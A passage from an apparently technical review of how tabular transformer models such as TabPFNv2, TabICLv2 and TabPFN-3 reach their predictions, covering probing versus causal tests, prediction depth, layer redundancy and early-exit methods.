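Hub poisoning hurt TabPFNv2, as expected if it takes an attention vote, but it hurt TabICLv2 almost as much. The difference of 0.4 points is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so the attack doesn't distinguish a model that votes from one that uses prototypes. In the main text, Biloš and colleagues compare these losses with the neural network's and conclude that the readouts are the source of the weakness. But their appendix shows that XGBoost, which takes no vote among neighbours, lost more than any of those three models. A control that flips the same number of labels at random would show how much of the loss comes from choosing central rows and how much from having 15 percent wrong labels.

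Rank warp separates the models more clearly, but not by readout. TabPFNv2 lost 8.0 points and Mitra lost 0.4, although both are supposed to use an attention vote. Biloš and colleagues attribute Mitra's resistance to its input processing, which converts the values in each column to quantiles, so rank warp hardly changes what the layers receive.

XGBoost's loss of 7.6 points under rank warp is unexpected, because a decision tree splits a column at a threshold and a change that preserves order should barely affect it. The cube root, which also preserves order, caused no loss. Rank warp must therefore disturb something besides spacing. The problem may be ties, which Biloš and colleagues break by row order, giving identical entries different ranks. Columns with few distinct values have many ties, and the losses on 16 tables with categorical columns were about twice as large, at 17.2 points for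 TabPFNv2 and 21.0 for TabICLv2. Or the ranks of context and query rows may no longer line up. Either problem would hurt many kinds of classifier, so the losses are weak evidence for a distance-based rule.

### Useful description or actual mechanism?

Biloš and colleagues present their rules as simple, testable descriptions of a model's inputs and outputs, "not claims about internal computation". In their view, the rules are useful because they predict where a model will fail, show that each model's representations suit a particular readout, and help identify the parts worth examining.

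This is a sensible position, because a description can be useful without matching the model's steps, and the rules did lead them to layer 9 of TabPFNv2, where the intervention had a large effect. The failure predictions are less convincing, given the results for XGBoost.

Elsewhere, Biloš and colleagues make stronger claims. They write that identifying the readout reveals "what each model actually computes", that TabICLv2 reaches the same accuracy "with a different algorithm", and that causal interventions confirm each rule. Such claims need a test of sufficiency, and their own fourth criterion for a surrogate rule requires one. The rule must keep matching the model after an intervention that preserves only the parts named in the rule. They suggest testing the vote by making attention equal everywhere except at layer 9, and testing prototypes by replacing the final representations with class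 averages.

For TabPFNv2, the evidence listed under this criterion is the experiment that flattens layer 9 itself, which removes the named part instead of preserving it. For TabICLv2, it is the poor accuracy of the attention vote on that model. Testing the vote changes only the readout, so it is not an intervention on the model. The vote has therefore passed a test of necessity on TabPFNv2, but the prototype rule has not yet been tested causally.

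### From decoding to causal tests in language models

Researchers who study language models have debated this problem for longer. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how much a readout can memorise, but not whether the model uses what the readout finds. Belinkov's 2022 survey of probing classifiers is a standard reference for this limitation. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside*, an accurate readout can mislead because it may detect something correlated with the property of interest, such as word frequency instead of part of speech, or because it may find the property itself when later layers ignore it. The review therefore concludes that probing alone usually gives no usable understanding of a model's mechanism. Vilas and colleagues likewise warn that linear readouts of vision transformers may not find the features that matter for the classification.

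*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports an example of unused information. When a language model had chosen the wrong value from about 50 candidates, a linear readout of its last layer still found the correct one 73.9 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent by chance.

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests whether a model uses a property that a readout can recover. The researcher finds the directions from which a linear readout can recover the property, removes them from the representation, and runs the rest of the model on what remains. If the model's predictions hardly change, it was not relying on those directions. Elazar and colleagues found that a readout's accuracy on a property poorly predicts how much the model depends on it.

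Later experiments confirm that a readout can agree with a model's answer even when the model doesn't compute its answer that way. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a readout that predicts whether Gemma-2-9B-Instruct represents a statement as true or false. The researchers split the representation into features and ranked them twice, once by alignment with the readout and once by influence on the model's output. The two rankings shared only about 12 percent of their features. Removing the shared features changed up to 27 percent of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the readout changed 6 percent, and removing the same number of random features changed 1 percent.

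A readout's quality may still give some indication of its causal relevance. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looks for a direction that predicts when a language model will give in and change its answer. Removing this direction had no effect in two models where its validation scores were 0.632 and 0.710, though even the lower score was statistically significant. In a third model, where the score was 0.778, removing it made the model change its answer 4.8 percentage points less often. Three models are too few to establish a threshold, but a statistically significant score is not enough to show that a direction affects the model's behaviour.

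### Why class averages may point in a useful direction

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that Marks and Tegmark (2024) found the difference between two class averages to be more causally involved in a language model's output than the direction found by logistic regression. This is the most encouraging result for prototype readouts, which separate two classes along that difference.

A likely reason is how the two kinds of readout treat directions with little variation. For two classes with averages $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, a classical way to find a good separating direction is the Fisher discriminant:

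$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes. Suppose the class averages differ by 1 along one coordinate and by 0.01 along another, and the standard deviations within each class are also 1 and 0.01. Both coordinates separate the classes equally well. The discriminant divides each difference by the variance, which gives weights of 1 and 100. Both coordinates contribute equally to its score, but its direction lies almost entirely along the second. The difference between the averages lies almost entirely along the first. Later layers also compute weighted sums of coordinates, so a coordinate that hardly varies will have little influence on them unless their weights for it are very large.

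*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) supports this explanation. It compares linear readouts trained with and without a penalty on large weights. In one test, the unpenalized readout had 91.5 percent of its weight on a single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$. Such directions had almost no causal effect, while the penalized readout relied on directions that strongly affected the output. In Llama-2-7B, a search through combinations of the 100 most heavily weighted directions also found none with a causal effect.

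A penalty on large weights moves a trained readout towards the difference between class averages. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses this connection to define a range of directions from the Fisher discriminant to the difference between averages. Each direction can be used both to read the model's representations and to shift them, so a researcher can check whether the best direction for reading is also the best for changing the output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* already uses different directions for the two purposes, with the difference between averages tracing the model's computation and a corrected direction measuring accuracy.

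The same approach would work on TabICLv2. A researcher could take a query row that the model assigns to class A, add $\mu_B - \mu_A$ to its vector in a middle layer, and run the remaining layers. If the answer changed to B, and random vectors of the same length didn't have that effect, this would be evidence that later layers respond to the direction between the class averages. The model might still have arranged the vectors this way without computing an average.

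The researcher would have to repeat the test at every layer, because good readouts can cover a much wider range of layers than effective interventions. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a one-dimensional readout of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text, along an axis built from the centroids of its visual and text embeddings. The readout is informative from layer 0 to layer 15, but pushing the representations along that axis has its largest effect at layer 5. In BAGEL, another such model, a readout works in some layers, but pushing along a single axis has no effect.

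## If an early layer gives the answer, are later layers needed?

Most inputs reach their final class well before the last layer, but a minority still need the later layers. In TabPFN-3, the tabular model whose head takes an attention vote, at least 72 percent of predictions have settled by the tenth of 24 layers. The later layers mainly help rows that lie close to rows of another class. Stopping early to save computation is hard, because nobody can be certain that a prediction has settled until the model has finished.

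Average accuracy can't show which inputs need the extra layers. If a readout is right on 82 percent of inputs at an early layer and 86 percent at the last, the layers in between may have corrected the predictions for 4 percent of inputs and changed nothing else, or they may have corrected 10 percent and made 6 percent wrong.

### Following one input through the layers

The prediction depth of Baldock and colleagues describes a single input. Let $\hat{y}^{(l)}$ be the class that wins a vote among the 30 nearest training examples after layer $l$, with $l = 0$ for the raw input, and let $\hat{y}$ be the network's final output. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every vote matches that output:

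$$d = \min\{\,l : \hat{y}^{(k)} = \hat{y} \text{ for all } k \geq l\,\}$$

Suppose the votes on a photograph at layers 0 to 6 are ship, truck, truck, ship, truck, truck, truck, and the final output is "truck". The prediction depth is 4. The votes at layers 1 and 2 also match the output, but they don't count because the vote at layer 3 differs.

Baldock and colleagues used the convolutional networks ResNet18 and VGG16 and a plain network with seven hidden layers, on four image datasets. They did not study transformers. For their main comparisons they trained 250 networks per setting, each on a random 90 percent of the training images, so each image was left out of the training data for about 25 networks.

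On these unseen images, predictions with a small depth were more often right. They were also more stable across networks with different training images and random starting weights, which mostly gave the same answer. The networks learned such images sooner, as their predictions stopped changing after fewer training steps. In a separate test with 25 copies of ResNet18, the prediction depth in one copy predicted how consistently the other 24 classified an image.

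A stable prediction can still be wrong, and for some images with a small depth, most networks gave the same wrong answer. In *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025) applied the measure to VGG16 and found that it misclassified a truck without a cabin as a ship at a very small depth. Later layers also sometimes lose a correct answer. Meng and colleagues found a group of images, many of them cats, for which votes in the inner layers consistently gave the true class but the network's final output did not. Baldock and colleagues likewise greatly improved accuracy on one kind of difficult image by classifying it from a middle layer.

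A researcher can compute the prediction depth only after running the whole network, because the definition uses the final output. At layer 2 in the example above, the vote has been "truck" twice in a row, and there is no way to know yet that the next will be "ship". A researcher therefore can't use prediction depth to decide when to stop the network.

### Why would a prediction stop changing?

Transformers show a similar pattern when researchers read each layer with the model's own output head instead of a neighbour vote. In 2022, Geva and colleagues described saturation events, in which the model's final prediction becomes the top candidate at some layer and stays on top in all later layers.

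*Tracing Representation Progression* (2025) proposes an explanation that assumes a transformer trained with weight decay moves its representations along the shortest path from their starting positions to their final ones. Under this assumption, the paper proves that cosine similarity to the final layer's representation rises from layer to layer, and it links this rise to a growing probability for the predicted class.

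The simplest version of the argument has each input move along a straight line. Let $h(t)$ be the point a fraction $t$ of the way along it, $c$ the final class and $j$ a rival. With a linear head, the lead of $c$ over $j$ is

$$(1-t)\,a_j + t\,b_j$$

where $a_j$ is the lead at the start and $b_j$ the lead at the end. Since $c$ wins in the end, $b_j$ is positive. If $a_j$ is negative, the lead changes sign exactly once, and if it is positive, it never does. Class $c$ therefore never falls behind a rival that it has overtaken, and once it has overtaken all of them the prediction is saturated.

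Real transformers follow such a path only approximately, and the paper includes the caveat that the similarity may not rise at every step for every input. If the path bends even once, a competing answer could become the closest match again.

The layer at which a prediction settles depends on how the model was trained as well as on how hard the input is. *Tracing Representation Progression* introduces aligned training, which applies the same head to every layer and minimises the average loss. On a small vision transformer adapted to the ten classes of CIFAR-10, this produced more early saturation and better accuracy in the early layers. When Baldock and colleagues reduced the winning class's lead in a network's output, however, predictions settled only in the last layers.

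### What the later layers of TabPFN-3 add

Gong and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of this question in a tabular transformer. They applied TabPFN-3's own head after each of its 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23, on 272 classification datasets with 105,801 test rows. They compute stabilisation depth with the same formula as prediction depth, but use the head's prediction instead of the neighbour vote, so it also requires the final output.

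Gong and colleagues count 72.2 percent of rows as early-stable, meaning that the class predicted after layer 9 is the final one and the prediction changes at most once over all 24 layers. For another 15.8 percent, the class after layer 9 is also the final one, but the prediction changes more than once. Gong and colleagues describe these rows as temporarily leaving their final class, but their rule also includes rows whose prediction changes twice before layer 9 and never again. The share of rows that have settled by layer 9 is therefore between 72 and 88 percent.

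Answers settle at later layers on harder datasets. In the easiest third of the datasets, 86 percent of rows were early-stable, compared with 54 percent in the hardest third.

The representations keep changing after the class has settled. Gong and colleagues measured this on the early-stable rows of the 60 datasets with the largest shares of such rows. Of the total layer-to-layer movement, 69 percent came after layer 9. That is only slightly more than an even share, since 14 of the 23 steps come after layer 9, but the last six steps accounted for 44 percent. The number of directions needed to cover 90 percent of the variance rose from 22.8 at layer 9 to 28.0 at layer 20, then fell to 13.3 at the last layer.

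Part of this late change is a widening gap between the classes. On the 105 datasets with more than two classes, Gong and colleagues measured the prototype margin, which is the query's cosine similarity to its closest prototype minus its similarity to the second closest. The average margin was 0.055 at layer 0, 0.125 at layer 9, 0.147 at layer 20 and 0.247 at layer 23. It grew by about two-thirds between layers 20 and 23, while the share of rows closest to the correct prototype rose only from 73.9 to 77.0 percent. Most of the late widening therefore makes an existing answer clearer without changing it.

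Later layers may still matter for the model's probabilities. Between layers 13 and 23, the head's log loss, which penalises a low probability for the correct class, fell on 58 of 60 datasets. A readout that reports only the predicted class would miss much of this improvement.

Accuracy also rises. The table shows the percentage of rows classified correctly on 72 datasets, first by a linear readout fitted separately to each layer and then by the model's own head.

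| Layer | Fitted readout | Model's own head |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 80.4 |
| 9 | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| 17 | 84.7 | 85.9 |
| 21 | 84.2 | 86.8 |
| 23 | 85.6 | 87.4 |

The head gains 7.0 points between layers 2 and 23, but part of that gain may be only because the head is poorly suited to the early layers. The fitted readout largely avoids this problem and still gains 3.4 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.1 to 4.8.

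The later layers raise accuracy by 3.4 points, reducing the error rate from 17.8 to 14.4 percent and removing about a fifth of the errors. More than half of this improvement has occurred by layer 9, and the fitted readout does no better at layer 21 than at layer 9.

Later layers help ambiguous rows most. For each row, Gong and colleagues used the input columns to measure the distance to the nearest row of another class, then divided it by the distance to the nearest row of the same class. A ratio below 1 means the closest row belongs to another class. The median ratio was 1.52 for early-stable rows and 0.81 for rows whose prediction switched repeatedly. Between layers 9 and 23, accuracy improved most for rows with low ratios and barely changed for those with high ratios.

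Even for ambiguous rows, the later layers turn some right predictions wrong. Among the most ambiguous rows, about 17 percent of the predictions that were right at layer 9 became wrong, and 30 percent of the wrong ones became right. Among the best separated, these figures were about 4 and 50 percent. The later layers therefore improve accuracy on the most ambiguous rows only if more than about 36 percent of the predictions at layer 9 are wrong. They help on these rows because there are so many errors to correct, even though each error is less likely to be corrected than one on an easy row.

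### Are the later layers redundant?

TabICLv2 looks like a good candidate for a shallower model, because a neighbour vote after the first of its 12 main layers is within four points of the whole model's accuracy. Removing any one of these layers lowers accuracy by less than three points. Biloš and colleagues conclude that the main layers, which hold nearly all of the weights, add little accuracy, and suggest that a lighter design could recover most of the performance with a fraction of the compute.

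The argument is reasonable if a user cares more about saving computation than about accuracy. But the four points amount to 23 percent of the neighbour vote's errors, slightly more than the fitted readout gained in TabPFN-3, so "marginal" seems too dismissive.

Rezaei Balef and colleagues skipped single layers in six tabular models and used their retrained heads to track performance across the remaining layers. When they skipped a middle or late layer, performance often dropped and then recovered over the next few layers, most clearly in TabPFNv2. They call this self-repair. Later layers generally could not make up for the loss of the first layer. Self-repair suggests that several layers can do the same work, so the model can compensate for losing one if enough of the others remain. A small loss from removing one layer therefore doesn't show that several could be removed at once.

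The best evidence for redundancy comes from models that Rezaei Balef and colleagues trained from scratch. These were three versions of nanoTabPFN, a small model with an architecture similar to TabPFNv2's. One had six different layers, one had a single layer applied once, and one applied a single layer up to six times in a row. The looped version performed almost identically to the six-layer version with only 20 percent of its parameters. The version that applied its layer once was clearly worse.

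The model therefore needed repeated computation, but not a different set of weights for each of the six layers. Looping one layer six times saves memory but takes about as much computing time as six separate layers. The experiment was also small, and all three versions performed worse than TabPFN-2.5.

Gong and colleagues replaced TabPFN-3's 24 different layers with one of its trained layers, applied repeatedly. Across ten datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points. Three datasets lost between 20 and 31 points each, while the other seven lost an average of only 1.8. Changing the order of the layers was more harmful. On 60 datasets, accuracy fell from 80.6 to 65.0 percent when they shuffled the layers and to 68.2 percent when they reversed them.

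The two sets of results are compatible because they test different claims. Suppose a network has to multiply a number by 64 in six steps. A looped network can learn to double the number at each step. A network with six separate layers may instead have learned to multiply by 4, 1, 8, 1, 2 and 1. Repeating its first layer six times would multiply the number by 4,096, and stopping after the third layer would multiply it by 32. Both answers are wrong, although a loop trained for the task would give the right one. Skipping the second layer would not change the answer, because that layer only multiplies by 1.

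Training a looped model tests whether the task requires different layers. Repeating a frozen layer tests whether the layers of an existing model all do the same thing. Stopping an existing model early and fitting a readout tests how much of the answer is available by that point. The looped model is a reason to try training smaller models, but it doesn't justify removing layers from TabPFN-3.

### Stopping early for easy inputs

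Instead of removing layers for every input, early exit stops the computation once an intermediate prediction seems reliable. This is a practical test of whether the later layers matter, and it requires a way to judge reliability before the final output is available.

Distances to class averages can be used to decide when a model should stop at an early layer. In 2022, Görmez, Dasari and Koyuncu proposed this method as E2CM (early exit via class means). Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025), in *HatePrototypes*, applied the idea to language models that detect hate speech. They fine-tuned two 12-layer transformers, BERT and OPT-125M, and used 500 examples per class to compute prototypes for hateful and non-hateful text at every layer.

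For a new text, the method compares the representation at each layer with both prototypes by cosine similarity. It stops at the first layer $l$ where

$$s_{(1)}^{(l)} - s_{(2)}^{(l)} \geq \delta$$

Here $s_{(1)}^{(l)}$ and $s_{(2)}^{(l)}$ are the larger and the smaller similarity, and $\delta$ is a threshold that the researchers choose. The rule needs no trained weights. With $\delta = 0.05$, a text with similarities of 0.91 and 0.89 would continue to the next layer. If the similarities there were 0.94 and 0.87, the text would exit with the class of the closer prototype.

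The table compares early exit with the complete model. The scores are macro-F1 in percent, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. F1 combines the share of a class's texts that the model finds with the share of its assignments to that class that are correct. HateXplain and OLID contain mostly explicit hate, while IHC and SBIC contain implicit hate, such as insinuations and stereotypes.

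| Model | Dataset | Complete model | Early exit | Average exit layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | HateXplain | 77.7 | 76.6 | 9.8 |
| BERT | OLID | 80.0 | 79.9 | 10.7 |
| BERT | IHC | 73.8 | 73.9 | 10.5 |
| BERT | SBIC | 82.3 | 82.1 | 10.5 |
| OPT | HateXplain | 78.6 | 77.6 | 9.5 |
| OPT | OLID | 80.8 | 81.1 | 8.9 |
| OPT | IHC | 75.8 | 74.2 | 8.5 |
| OPT | SBIC | 83.8 | 81.4 | 10.2 |

Proskurina and colleagues report that stopping early saves about 20 percent of the layers. Across the four datasets, the saving averages 23 percent for OPT but only 14 percent for BERT. Scores mostly stay within about a point of the full model's. Stopping early explains little of the largest loss, for OPT on SBIC, because prototypes score only 81.2 there even at the last layer.

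They also conclude that implicit hate needs more layers than explicit hate. SBIC exits later than HateXplain in both models, but the other two datasets don't fit this pattern. On average, BERT exits latest on OLID, which is explicit, and OPT exits earliest on IHC, which is implicit. Since the researchers tuned the threshold to reach a similar saving, these averages are a poor measure of how much depth each kind of text needs.

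Another approach, PABEE, treats a prediction as settled and exits when several consecutive layers give the same one. In the same experiments, PABEE with BERT scored 51.2 on OLID, far below the complete model, but 87.2 on SBIC, well above it. Agreement between neighbouring layers is evidently an unreliable sign that the last layer will give the same prediction.

A fixed margin threshold can also keep rows in the model long after their predictions have settled. In TabPFN-3, most predictions have settled by layer 9, but the average prototype margin is still below 0.15 at layer 20. A threshold of 0.15 would therefore keep a typical row in the model for at least ten unnecessary layers. A lower threshold would let more rows exit early, including some whose predictions were about to change. Proskurina and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each layer, which might help.

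Liu and Ye (2026), in *TabSwift*, trained the stopping rule instead. They froze their trained 24-layer tabular model and added two small networks to each layer. One predicts the answer, and the other estimates whether that answer is reliable enough to stop. The second network receives the query row's vector and a summary of several extra tokens that collect information about the whole table. The model exits at the first layer where the estimate passes a threshold.

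This gave a better balance between accuracy and the number of layers used than stopping when the predicted probabilities were concentrated enough on one class. A large share of rows could exit early with little loss of accuracy. On two datasets that Liu and Ye plotted, the rows that exited last lay where the two classes overlapped. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that ambiguous rows gain most from depth.

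The rule chooses the exit layer for each query separately. An earlier method by Küken, Purucker and Hutter chose it from the average uncertainty over all test rows, so it needed the whole test set at once. A bank that has to score each application as it arrives could not use that method.

How much time a separate exit for each query saves depends on how the queries arrive. A query row at layer 15 attends to the context rows' vectors at that layer, so the model has to compute the context rows up to the last layer that any query needs. If a thousand queries share one pass and a single ambiguous query goes through every layer, the context rows must too. When queries arrive one at a time, an early exit also stops the computation for the context, which saves much more time.
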